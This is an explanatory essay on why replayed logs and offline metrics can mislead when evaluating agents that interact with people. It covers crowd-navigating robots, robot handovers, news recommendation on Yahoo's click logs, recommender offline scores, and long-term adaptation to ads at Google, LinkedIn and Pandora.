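For example, a robot 0.6 m wide travels at 1 m/s down a corridor 10 m long and 2.4 m wide. Two people enter at the far end and walk side by side toward it at 1.25 m/s. Each is 0.5 m wide, and they leave 0.5 m between them and 0.45 m between each person and the nearest wall. The robot doesn't fit through any of these gaps. But if one person moves 0.3 m toward the other, the gap beside the wall grows to 0.75 m and the robot can pass.

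| What the robot does | Replayed walkers | Walkers who make room |
|---|---|---|
| Waits outside until they have left the corridor | Arrives after 18 s | Arrives after 18 s |
| Enters at once and keeps to the wall | Hits a walker after 4.4 s | Arrives after 10 s |

A robot does better in the replay if it waits for the corridor to empty. But if another pair enters every 5 s, the corridor never stays empty long enough, and the waiting robot runs out of time. Both robots then fail the test, although the second would have had no trouble among real people.

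We also cannot use a replay to distinguish reasonable reliance on others from bullying. A robot that needs a pedestrian to move over slightly and one that forces her to jump aside both hit the replayed pedestrian, because the recording does not react.

### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

Trautman's solution was a planner that predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. He rejected the simpler idea of predicting that people will give way to whatever the robot does, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His planner works roughly as follows:

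1. It draws many possible paths for the robot and for each person nearby.
2. It combines these into possible futures, each containing one path per person and one for the robot.
3. For every pair in a possible future, and at every moment, it multiplies that future's weight by 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where *d* is the distance between them, *h* sets how much room people need and α is just below 1.
4. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most likely future, then the planner starts again with new observations.

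With h = 0.5 m and α = 0.95, the factor for two people 1.5 m apart is 0.99, which barely changes the weight. It falls to 0.42 at 0.5 m and to 0.05 if they occupy the same spot. The most likely futures are therefore those in which everyone makes a little room. If someone evidently isn't going to move, the new observations outweigh the expectation that she will, and the robot goes around her.

For comparison, Trautman used a noncooperative planner that fixed each person's path at the most likely prediction and varied only the robot's path. It planned as if people would follow their predicted paths whatever the robot did, as recorded pedestrians do in a replay.

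He first tried the cooperative and noncooperative planners on ten recorded scenes from a university entrance. In each scene, both planners received the start and goal of a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. On average, the cooperative planner's path was 370 pixels long in the video image, the pedestrian's 378 and the noncooperative planner's 403.

In this test, replay favored the planner that relied on others, because the filmed crowd had already made room for the pedestrian. Trautman recognized that only a live test could show whether people would make room for a robot.

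Trautman ran that test in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, with a robot that had a tablet for a face and a sun hat on top. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor at no more than 0.3 m/s. When a collision seemed imminent, he stopped the robot and counted the run as unsafe. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, and the cooperative planner in 19% of 108 runs.

A simpler cooperative planner, with cruder predictions of where each person was heading, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. It still did much better than the noncooperative planner, despite that planner's more detailed predictions. Expecting people to cooperate therefore mattered more than predicting their destinations well.

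To avoid people, the noncooperative planner often crept along the walls, where small steering errors could cause a collision. In the filmed scenes, its caution had only made its paths longer. A third planner, which went straight ahead and slowed for anyone in its way, came closest to literally freezing. When the crowd averaged more than about 0.55 people per square meter, it made no progress and waited for people to leave.

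Trautman designed the cooperative planner and decided when to stop the robot, so his judgment may have influenced the results. He also walked within a few meters of the robot, which may have affected how people behaved. But he tried to behave the same way in every run, and these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 63% and 19%. Above 0.8 people per square meter, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, both planners usually failed.

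Some people also reacted to the robot in ways that film of an ordinary crowd would not contain. Many took pictures of it. One person noticed it turning on the spot in search of a way out and kept moving to stay in front of it. Trautman's team called this the "robot dance".

### Better predictions, similar navigation

In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested whether a better model of how people walk helps a robot navigate. They compared Social GAN, a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians, with the assumption that each person keeps walking at a constant speed and in a constant direction.

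Their planner compared ten directions over the next second. Social GAN predicted the paths of the robot and the people together, and the planner favored moves close to the path it predicted for the robot. The researchers tested the network with one prediction per person and with 20.

They used a self-balancing robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 m, under three conditions. In the first, three people walked naturally between the corners. In the second, one person walked straight ahead and left all the avoiding to the robot. In the third, one person set off across the room and then suddenly turned back. Each prediction method had 20 trials in the first condition and 10 in each of the others. These were the average distances between predicted and actual positions:

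| Prediction method | Natural walking | No avoidance | Sudden turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN, 20 predictions | 0.26 m | 0.28 m | 0.35 m |
| Social GAN, one prediction | 0.36 m | 0.39 m | 0.50 m |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.39 m | 0.33 m | 0.46 m |

The network with 20 predictions was the most accurate in every condition, but the planners showed no statistically significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how quickly it reached its goal. There were too few trials to establish that the planners were equally good, but the results suggest that any benefit was modest compared with the variation between trials.

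The network's advantage in accuracy may also be partly an artifact of the scoring. In their tests on recordings and in simulation, Poddar and colleagues counted only the most accurate of the network's 20 predictions. If they did the same in the lab, the network had 20 chances to be right, compared with one for the simpler method. With a single prediction, the network was more accurate only when people walked naturally.

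Poddar and colleagues suggest two reasons why the planner benefited so little. Errors were often close to 1 m, which is large in such a small room. The robot's movements also affected the people it was trying to predict, so when the planner chose a move that the network did not expect, the network's prediction of everyone else was probably wrong too.

Which method was more accurate depended on the pedestrians. Social GAN was more accurate than the constant-speed method in one of five recorded scenes, less accurate in another and about the same in three. The constant-speed method was more accurate among simulated pedestrians controlled by ORCA, probably because they often walked in perfectly straight lines. In simulation, too, neither method led to clearly better navigation.

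Participants said informally that the robot seemed safer, more comfortable and more predictable with Social GAN. Measurements of distance and travel time did not capture that impression, nor could a recording of people who had never encountered the robot.

### Simulated and real people around robots

Replay would favor the robot that waits outside the corridor, but simulated pedestrians who yield too readily can cause the opposite error and favor one that barges in. *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios* (Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis, 2024) reports that researchers often simulate people who are either unaware of the robot or far too ready to yield. When everyone yields, a robot that drives straight ahead without looking can outperform advanced planners.

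A collision-free run among real people may also reflect the pedestrians' skill rather than the robot's. Most robots in the studies that Stratton and colleagues reviewed were slower than a walking person, and videos often showed people stepping around a robot that did little to avoid them. This is less of a problem for Trautman's comparison, because every planner drove the same slow robot.

Stratton and colleagues also ran eight navigation methods through simulated scenes, with 500 scenes for each condition. Performance fell most consistently when crowds were denser or corridors narrower. People most need to make room for each other in these conditions, so a replay is least informative there.

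Researchers can also learn how people respond to robots from recordings made with a robot present. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz, 2024) adds a separate repulsive force from the robot to the Social Forces model. The model's average error in predicting the positions of people near the robot was 0.75 m when it treated the robot as another pedestrian, and 0.59 m with the separate force.

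The researchers conclude that people keep a different distance from a robot than from each other. This is plausible, but they fitted the push between pedestrians to data on people far from the robot, and the robot's push to data on people near it. Some of the improvement may simply come from using more relevant data.

Agrawal and colleagues' simulator runs each scene twice, once with the robot repelling pedestrians and once without, and measures how far the pedestrians' paths differ. SocNavBench can only approximate this comparison. However, the measured difference depends on the simulator's model of pedestrians, in which the robot can only repel them. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that real people may also ignore a robot or approach it. *The Robot-Pedestrian Influence Dataset for Learning Distinct Social Navigation Forces* (2025) provides recordings of all three responses, which could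 help a simulator include people who approach the robot out of curiosity as well as those who step aside.

Whether a robot has behaved well is a broader question than how far it pushed people off their paths. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adapting its behavior so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. They recommend judging robots by eight principles:

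- safety
- comfort
- legibility (others can tell what the robot is trying to do)
- politeness
- following social norms
- understanding others
- proactivity (taking the initiative to prevent or resolve problems)
- suitability to the context

A replay can provide some evidence about safety, and about comfort as far as it depends on distance. It is of little use for testing legibility, because the recorded people are not trying to work out where the robot is going. Proactivity also depends on how people respond. If a robot and a person reach an elevator together, the robot might propose that the person go in first, but this helps only if the person understands and goes in.

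Francis and colleagues also recommend weighing the principles according to the robot's task. A robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor may reasonably be less polite than one making a routine delivery. They propose common measurements and a shared interface for simulators, which would make it easier to run the same robot among different kinds of simulated people.

### Taking an object from a recorded hand

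A robot that takes an object from someone's hand depends more on what that person does than a robot that passes her in a corridor. *HandoverSim* (Chao, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) tests robots on this task using 1,000 recordings of ten people picking up 20 different objects and offering them across a table. No robot was on the other side during the recordings, and the people were offering the objects to an imagined partner.

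Each recording lasts just under 3 s. The simulator replays it, then holds the hand in its final position until the test ends. The hand lets go once both fingers of the robot's gripper have touched the object for 0.1 s. The robot succeeds if it brings the object to a target area near its base. It fails if it touches the hand, drops the object or takes more than 13 s.

Chao and colleagues tested several programs on the 144 scenes in the standard test, giving them the exact positions of the hand and the objects. One of them, GA-DDPG, is a neural network that had learned to grasp stationary objects.

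| Program | Success | Touched the hand | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMG Planner, which waits for the hand to stop and then plans once | 62.5% | 27.8% | 9.7 s |
| Reactive planner, which adjusts as the hand moves | 64.6% | 17.4% | 4.9 s |
| GA-DDPG, waiting for the hand to stop | 50.0% | 4.9% | 7.3 s |
| GA-DDPG, starting at once | 36.8% | 9.0% | 4.8 s |

The reactive planner succeeded in only three more scenes than OMG Planner, although it was much faster. GA-DDPG did better when it waited for the hand to stop. Both results depend partly on the recorded hand staying perfectly still once it stops. A real person's arm might sink a few centimeters while she waited, and a program that had planned only once would reach for the wrong place. Replay would not expose this error, so in this respect it makes the task too easy.

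In other ways, replay makes the task too hard. A real giver can turn a mug so that the handle faces the robot, move her fingers out of the way or bring the object closer. OMG Planner chooses a grasp without accounting for the hand, which helps explain why it touched the hand so often. Some people would have moved their fingers in time. Others might have been startled by the approaching gripper and pulled the object away, so that a handover that succeeded in replay would have failed.

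Chao and colleagues call the assumption of a giver who never adapts "rather naive", but defend it for situations where someone busy with another task holds out an object without looking. The recording is a reasonable stand-in for that person if she can keep her arm still, but it is less suitable for a giver who watches the robot and tries to help.

A comparison of the benchmark with a user study of real people also found a positive correlation in performance. This is encouraging for developers who want to know which program is likely to work better. As with the driving benchmarks, though, a correlation doesn't show that the scores are accurate. To check how realistic the motionless hand is, a tester could record how far real givers move their hands after the robot starts to reach, and whether those movements help or hinder the robot.

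These questions matter more when the recordings are also used for training. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) describes a robot that learns in HandoverSim's environment. A robot trained entirely with replayed hands could learn that waiting is always safe, because the hand never tires or moves away. It also gets no practice making its intentions clear, because the recorded giver cannot respond by helping.

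*R2HandoverSim* (2026) tests the opposite task in simulation, with the robot offering an object and a person taking it. A replayed hand would suit this task even less, because it would miss the object unless the robot happened to hold it where the recorded person had reached.

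## News recommendations tested on logged clicks

Unlike a car or a robot arm, a news site can safely act at random by showing some visitors random articles and logging who clicks. Researchers at Yahoo used such a log for the best-supported form of replay, which gives the same results as a live test on average if a few assumptions hold.

### Keeping only the choices that match

In 2009, Yahoo's front page highlighted one story at a time from a pool of about 20, which editors refreshed every hour. For a random sample of page views, Yahoo picked the highlighted story at random. It logged the story, whether the visitor clicked, and information about the visitor such as age, gender and location. One week in May produced about 36 million of these page views.

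Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used this log to test agents that choose a story for each visitor and learn from the clicks. An agent will often choose a story that the visitor never saw, and the log cannot supply her response to it. The researchers' method skips those visits:

1. Start with an empty memory for the agent and a score of zero.
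2. Take the next visit from the log, and give the agent the information about the visitor and the available stories.
3. Let the agent choose a story, using whatever it has in its memory.
4. If the visitor saw a different story, discard the visit, leave the agent's memory unchanged and return to step 2.
5. If she saw the same story, add 1 to the score if she clicked, and add the visit to the agent's memory.
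6. Stop after keeping *T* visits. The estimated click rate is the score divided by *T*.

Yahoo's method, unlike a traffic replay, counts a visit only if the agent picks the article that the visitor was shown, so every click it counts is a real reaction to that article.

For example, suppose that a site has three stories and that half of its visitors are sports fans. A random log of 6,000 visits contains about 1,000 for each combination of visitor and story, with these numbers of clicks:

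| Visitors | Sports story | Political story | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fans | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Others | 20 | 80 | 50 |

The agent under test shows the sports story to fans and the political story to everyone else. The method keeps 2,000 visits with 180 clicks, a click rate of 9%. In a live test, half the visitors would click 10% of the time and the other half 8%, for the same average of 9%.

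The random choice of stories is essential. If the old system had shown the sports story only to fans, the test of an agent that showed it to everyone would keep only visits by fans. The agent would score 10%, although its live click rate would be 6%.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

Li and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased under two main assumptions:

- Each visit is an independent draw from a fixed population. The draw determines both the visitor's characteristics and how she would respond to each of the *K* stories.
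- The logging policy chose every story with probability 1/*K*, whoever the visitor was and whatever had happened before.

The theorem applies to any agent, including one that learns. For every possible sequence *h* of *T* kept visits,

P(*h* in the replay) = P(*h* in a live test).

The average result of many replays therefore equals the agent's expected live click rate over *T* visits. Each replay needs *KT* logged visits on average to collect those *T* visits.

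The proof works through the visits one at a time. Before the first visit, the agent's memory is empty in both the replay and the live test. Now suppose that after some number of kept visits, every possible memory is equally likely in both. The next visitor comes from the same population in both, and an agent with the same memory makes each choice with the same probability. In the replay, the probability that the next logged visit has a particular visitor, response and story, and that the agent chooses that story, is

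P(visitor and her responses) × P(agent chooses the story | visitor, memory) × 1/*K*.

The last factor is the same for every visitor, story and response, so discarding the mismatches removes the same fraction of every kind of visit and leaves their proportions unchanged. The next kept visit therefore has the same distribution as the next live visit, and the memory that includes it has the same distribution as the live memory. The same argument applies to each later visit up to *T*.

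The theorem holds for an agent that adapts to its visitors, but only if the visitors do not adapt to the agent. Each visitor sees one story, responds and leaves. A log can match this encounter completely because the encounter consists of one action and one reaction.

An unbiased method can still give a misleading result in a single run. Suppose everyone clicks on story 1 and nobody clicks on story 2. An agent picks one of the stories based on a random characteristic of its first visitor and shows only that story from then on. Its expected click rate is 50%, but every run gives either 0% or 100%, however long the log is.

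For an agent that does not learn, the error is roughly proportional to √(*Kg*/*L*), where *K* is the number of stories, *g* the click rate and *L* the number of logged visits. With 20 stories, a click rate of 5% and 40 million visits, the typical error is about 0.016 percentage points.

### Yahoo's comparison with live visitors

In replay, an agent called LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard method that ignored visitors' characteristics. LinUCB predicts how likely a visitor is to click on each story and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it sometimes tries stories it has little data on.

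In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) then checked the replay method against live results. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo's live system showed one group of visitors whichever story had the highest estimated click rate at the time. The researchers replayed the same choices on about 40 million visits from those days, each with a randomly chosen story. The replayed and live click rates were very close, both for individual stories and for each day overall.

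They also compared three agents that learn. One chose the most popular story overall, another the most popular story within the visitor's age and gender group, and a third predicted clicks from each visitor's characteristics. This comparison was harder because editors sometimes forced a story onto the page, and the log did not show when. For each agent and day, the researchers divided the replayed click rate by the live one. If replay changes two agents' click rates by the same factor, their ratios should rise and fall together, with a slope of 1 when plotted against each other.

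The slope was 1.019 for the first two agents over 16 days, and 1.113 for the first and third over 18 days. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares agents reliably. The evidence is convincing for the first pair. For the second, replay overstated one agent's click rate by about 11% relative to the other's, if the fitted line passes through zero. That is almost as large as the 12.5% gain LinUCB achieved in replay. Some of the discrepancy between replay and the live system may come from live delays, such as failures to fetch a visitor's data in time, which replay leaves out.

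Returning visitors caused another problem. While a story was the most popular, live visitors saw it every time they came back, which probably made them less likely to click on it. Visitors in the random group usually saw a different story each time. The researchers therefore counted a visitor's consecutive views of the same story as a single view.

This is a sensible correction for repetition, but it also shows a limit of the theorem. When visitors remember what they saw, the test requires P(click | story, earlier recommendations), but the earlier recommendations in a random log are not the ones the new agent would have made.

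### Less time to learn

News also breaks the assumption that the choices stay the same. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, point out that replay makes time run *K* times faster for an agent that learns, where *K* is the number of available stories. With 20 stories, replay keeps one visit in 20, so if a story stays online for ten hours, the agent has only half an hour's worth of visits to learn from. A longer log doesn't help because the additional visits involve other stories.

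This favors agents that learn something crude quickly over ones that learn something better but more slowly. Nicol and colleagues think this is the most likely reason an agent that ignored visitors' characteristics won a contest that used replay on Yahoo's data.

To fix this, they draw visits from the log, with repeats, until the test has *K* times as many visits as the log. The agent then keeps about as many as it would have had live. They also make small random changes to the visitors' data so that the agent does not just memorize the duplicates. This gives the agent more practice, although the duplicates contain no new clicks.

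### Logs that are not uniformly random

Few sites want to show every story equally often. If the old system still chose partly at random, and the site recorded the probabilities, a tester can use importance weighting. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, describe the standard version:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ [π_new(*a* | *x*) / π_old(*a* | *x*)] × *r*

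Here *n* is the number of logged visits, *x* is the visitor's characteristics, *a* is the story she saw, and *r* is 1 if she clicked and 0 otherwise. π_old is the probability that the old system chooses that story for that visitor, and π_new is the probability that the new agent does. A story appears in the log with frequency π_old, so multiplying by π_new/π_old gives it the frequency it would have under the new agent.

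Suppose the old system showed story A 90% of the time and story B 10% of the time, while the new agent does the reverse. In 1,000 visits, A got 45 clicks from 900 views and B got 8 clicks from 100 views. Each click on A has a weight of 1/9 and each click on B a weight of 9, so the estimate is (45/9 + 8 × 9)/1,000, or 7.7%. This is correct if the true click rates are 5% and 8%. But one more click on B would raise the estimate by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for one more click on A. The result depends more heavily on a few visits when the old system rarely did what the new agent does.

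The method requires π_old to be above zero wherever π_new is. If the old system had always shown A and had 50 clicks from 1,000 views, each click would have a weight of 0.1 and the estimate would be 0.5%. Nothing in the calculation would show that the log has no data on B.

A tester can instead fit a model that predicts clicks for any story. This usually gives steadier estimates, but errors in the model's predictions make the estimates wrong too. *Doubly robust* methods combine such a model with importance weighting.

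Companies generally use offline estimates to screen candidates and then choose between them with an A/B test. But when Konishi and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons of two fairly similar recommenders, an A/B test picked the worse one 27% of the time, while an offline estimate using importance weighting did so 9% of the time.

Importance weighting estimates both click rates from the same visits, so if those visitors happen to click a lot, both estimates rise and the difference between them changes less. An A/B test uses two separate groups, and a chance difference between them can make the worse recommender look better. However, the simulated people responded only to the item in front of them. The result is good evidence about sampling noise, but it gives no reason to expect offline estimates to detect a change in people's habits.

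### The cost of longer sessions

If a reader's response depends on what she saw earlier in the session, a tester has to match the whole sequence of recommendations. When the old system chose evenly among ten articles at each step, the share of matching sessions falls by a factor of ten with every step:

| Steps | Share of sessions that match | Matches in 40 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 4,000,000 |
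| 2 | 1 in 100 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 400 |
| 7 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 4 |

Suppose a site wants to know what share of readers come back the day after a session of five recommendations. If the true figure is 20%, an estimate from 400 sessions has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so an improvement of 1 point would be too small to detect reliably.

Importance weighting does not avoid this problem. Each matching step has a weight of 10, and the weights multiply to 100,000 over five steps. The problem is much smaller if the two systems often agree. If the old system has a 50% chance of making the new agent's choice at each step, one session in 32 matches. Logs are therefore better for testing small changes than for testing a very different agent.

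Lists of recommendations cause the same difficulty within a single visit. A site that shows an ordered list of five articles from a pool of 250 can choose from about 940 billion lists. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, note that methods like importance weighting still do not scale to the number of situations and choices that recommenders face.

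Researchers therefore usually test recommenders on logs without randomization. They hide part of each person's history and score a recommender on how well it predicts the hidden items. One common score, *recall at 20*, is the share of hidden items that appear among the recommender's top 20. Like displacement error in driving, this is an open-loop test, and it has a similar weakness. Hidasi and Czapp observe that a perfect predictor would recommend what people were going to choose anyway.

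Careless scoring can make the test even less informative. To save computing time, some researchers rank the hidden item against only 100 random others instead of the whole catalog. Hidasi and Czapp calculate that, with this shortcut, an item ranked 1,490th out of 10,000 would have a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20.

### When the log is missing people's answers

Offline scores can fail just because the log lacks most people's opinions of most items. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) studied this problem in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* without deploying any recommender, so a recommender's effect on users cannot explain their results.

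In one of their two comparisons, the researchers ranked 97 versions of various recommenders with the usual test on MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings. They then ranked the same versions by how interested 51 MovieLens users were in the recommended films. Far fewer answers were missing for this second ranking because these users had judged many films that they had never rated.

The researchers compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For the result they considered most useful, finding ten films that people were very interested in, the best version of the usual test reached only 0.29, meaning it put about 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. With lists of 100 films, the best figure was 0.43. Two recommenders that did especially well on the fuller judgments ranked no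 higher than 22nd and 23rd in any version of the usual test. The sample of 51 people is small, and interest in seeing a film is not the same as a rating afterwards, but the disagreement is large.

*Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (Beel, 2015) found similar problems on a live service. Docear, a program for organizing notes and references, made 430,893 recommendations of research papers to 4,700 users. Four offline scores correlated with the click rate at only 0.28 to 0.48, while users' ratings of the recommendations correlated with it at 0.78.

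One of Docear's methods recommended articles about academic writing to every user. Its offline scores were close to zero, but users clicked on 4.11% of its recommendations. Beel blames incomplete data for the mismatch. An offline test treats the papers that researchers have already collected or cited as the right answers, but researchers don't know all the relevant papers, which is why they need a recommender.

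This is probably only part of the explanation. Docear's users hardly ever cited the writing guides they clicked on, so the click rate and the offline scores also measured different kinds of usefulness.

Other differences depended on how people came to see the recommendations. Users clicked on 9.14% of recommendations they had asked for, but only 3.67% of those that appeared automatically when the program started. A list of the papers someone owns cannot predict that difference.

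### When the users change

In a simulation, researchers can separate the effects of missing data from those of changing users because they decide whether the users change. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), Krauth, Dean and colleagues tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. They first trained each recommender on ratings of randomly chosen items, which removed the bias from an earlier system's choices. They then had it recommend items to simulated users and retrained it on the results.

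In all six environments, recommenders with better offline scores generally got higher ratings from the simulated users, although the gains shrank as offline scores improved.

The most informative comparison used two environments with the same initial tastes and the same offline data. In one, users' tastes stayed fixed. In the other, each recommendation made a user like its topic a little more and all other topics a little less, and too many items on one topic bored the user. Any difference in results between the two must come from how users changed.

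One recommender, TopPop, offered everyone the items with the highest average ratings. When users' tastes were fixed, it did no better than random recommendations. When tastes could change, it did much better than random because it pushed everyone toward the same few topics. Its offline score was close to that of random recommendations and did not reflect this improvement. Average interest in two of the topics rose from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale. By contrast, CF-NADE, a neural network, did considerably worse when tastes could change than when they were fixed.

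Another neural network, AutoRec, barely beat random recommendations at first but quickly matched the best recommenders once it could learn from ratings of its own choices. Its offline score was too low mainly because the initial data did not suit it, and more data solved that problem.

These users changed according to formulas, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about real people. Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, looked for a similar pattern among 4,287 visitors to a Czech travel agency's website. They scored 800 versions of three recommenders offline and tried 12 of those versions live. For visitors who had viewed only one or two tours, versions that ranked the hidden items higher offline tended to get more clicks. The relationship weakened as people viewed more tours and reversed for those who had viewed at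 least 16.

Peska and Vojtas suggest that experienced visitors had already seen the obvious choices and wanted something new. This is plausible, but the 928 clicks were divided among 12 recommenders and four levels of experience. That leaves an average of only about 19 clicks per combination, so the reversal could be partly noise. Visitors who looked at many tours may also have differed from the others from the start. To show that browsing changed their preferences, the researchers would need to follow the same people over time.

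Two of the 12 live versions recommended tours with similar features and had almost identical offline ranking scores. Yet among visitors who had viewed up to five tours, one had a click rate of 1.12% and the other 0.56%, the best and worst results in the test. The less successful version almost never showed people a tour they had already looked at. Peska and Vojtas think it offered too much novelty, since visitors may trust a recommender more if they recognize some of its suggestions.

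### Recent results from live platforms

Offline scores can predict live results well when the candidates are similar. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested five settings of one model on the German shopping site OTTO. The settings differed in how much weight the model gave to clicks and orders. Over about 26.5 million impressions, a 1% increase in recall at 20 went with an increase of about 0.9% in the click rate. The five settings shared the same design and training data, so any gaps in the log probably affected them similarly.

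The evidence for offline testing is less favorable when the recommenders work differently. In *ZoRRO*, Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026) compared two on the Danish news site Ekstra Bladet. ZoRRO is a formula that favors recent articles resembling those a person has read, while NRMS is a neural network with 323,152 adjustable numbers. Offline, ZoRRO ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one 63.8% of the time, compared with 62.5% for NRMS. In a six-day live test, however, NRMS had the higher click rate, at 4.33% compared with 4.19% for ZoRRO. Each had about 1.6 million impressions, so the difference in click rate is probably not due to chance.

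Both methods clearly beat a list of the most popular articles, which had a click rate of 2.96% and also did worse offline. The offline test therefore identified the weak method but ranked the two strong ones in the wrong order, much as NAVSIM did with driving programs.

ZoRRO and NRMS also recommended very different articles despite their similar click rates. General news made up 47% of ZoRRO's recommendations but only 21% of those from NRMS, which recommended more sport. Six days of clicks cannot show which selection would keep readers coming back.

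Other parts of a website can also reduce the effect of a better recommender. *PAIR* (2026) describes a method for recommending people on LinkedIn Premium. The method improved results both offline and live, but the live gain was smaller. The method only selects candidates, and a second program ranks them, so some of its improvements never reach the user.

When an agent's live result differs from its replayed estimate, a site can investigate whether the log was too small or the agent changed its visitors' habits. To do this, the site keeps showing some visitors random recommendations while the agent serves others. If the log was too small, the replayed estimate should move toward the live result as more random visits come in. If the agent has changed its visitors' habits, more random visits will not close the gap, and it may widen over the following weeks as people learn what to expect from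 the recommendations.

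## Users who change their habits in response to ads and recommendations

A live test measures how people respond to an agent while the test is running, but they may respond differently a few months later. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that starts returning worse results. People search more at first, then begin to abandon the search engine. A two-week test that counted searches would make the worse results look better.

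Some of the best measurements of this kind of adaptation come from online advertising, where a company can vary the ads that millions of people see and follow their behavior for months.

### The same ads after different histories

People who often see poor ads on Google's search page may learn to ignore ads there, which Google's researchers call *ads blindness*. People who see good ones may become more likely to click, which they call *ads sightedness*. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measures both:

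1. Show two groups the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, show group A the usual ads and group B the new ones.
3. Show both groups the same ads again, and attribute any difference in clicking to what they saw in step 2.

The last step is necessary because the immediate effect of the new ads can change during the test. Suppose group B sees extra ads, which are less relevant than the usual ones. In the first week, A clicks on 10% of its ads and B on 8%. Over the next three months, B learns to click less, but advertisers also improve the extra ads for Christmas, which offsets part of the drop. A is still at 10% and B is at 7.6%, only 5% lower than in the first week. When both groups go back to the usual ads, A clicks on 10% and B on 9%, which shows that learning reduced B's clicking by 10%.

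The quantity that Google measures is

P(click | same ads, history B) − P(click | same ads, history A).

A replay of group A's clicks would implicitly assume that this difference is zero.

This comparison can't measure learning until the three months are over. Google therefore added a second one, which gives a result every day. Each day, Google draws a new random sample from a large pool of people who otherwise get the usual ads, and shows them the new ads for that day only. Both this sample and group B see the new ads that day, but only group B is used to them.

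Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, roughly following the curve

change after *t* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/τ)),

where *L* is the eventual change and τ sets the pace. The same pace fitted all ten changes reasonably well. If τ were 60 days, for example, a two-week test would catch 21% of the eventual change and a three-month test 78%.

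The learned changes were often much smaller than the immediate effects, so even a modest seasonal shift could hide them in an ordinary A/B test. The method may also underestimate them because Google identified people by cookies, small files that let a website recognize a browser. Someone in group B who also searched on another device could see the usual ads there, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

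### Predicting what people will learn

Google could not run a three-month study for every change to its ads, so the researchers looked for early measurements that would predict the eventual effect. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that blindness and sightedness depend on the quality of the ads people have seen or clicked on. Quality here means how relevant the ad is and how good its landing page is. A short test can measure both, and the researchers' model uses them to predict how much people's clicking will eventually change.

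Lucas thought this kind of evidence from several earlier policies was necessary. The model works for a fairly large class of changes to Google's ad system, but Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the page's appearance much harder to model. They also had very little data, since each data point took about three months to collect. Several points came from similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the cases used to test it closely resemble those used to build it.

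The studies informed two decisions at Google. In 2011, it changed the auction that determines which ads appear to give more weight to whether people are satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, because the learned effects on smartphones were strong. A short A/B test might have supported showing more ads. The researchers reported that the cut was good for both users and the business.

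### How long adaptation takes

LinkedIn borrowed Google's daily comparison to study ads in its news feed. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, gave groups of about a million members a fixed spacing between ads. Another 50 million or so members got the spacing under test only 0.42% of the time, so they had no chance to get used to it. The learned effect is

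(click rate of the fixed group − click rate of the occasional group) / click rate of the occasional group.

Members who regularly saw more ads became less likely to click on them, and members who saw fewer became more likely to click. As at Google, these changes were much smaller than the immediate effects. Most were still developing after three months.

People who used LinkedIn every day settled into new habits quickly, while those who had not visited in the past month took longer, probably because people learn from visits rather than from time passing. In three months, a daily user makes about 90 visits and a monthly user only three. A test that is long enough for an agent's most frequent users can therefore be much too short for everyone else.

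Users can take more than a year to adapt. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an internet radio service. For 21 months, Pandora gave nine groups different numbers of ads. The group averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads heard per hour.

A 1% increase in ads reduced listening time by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end of the experiment. The difference between the groups kept growing for a year and mostly leveled off after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three.

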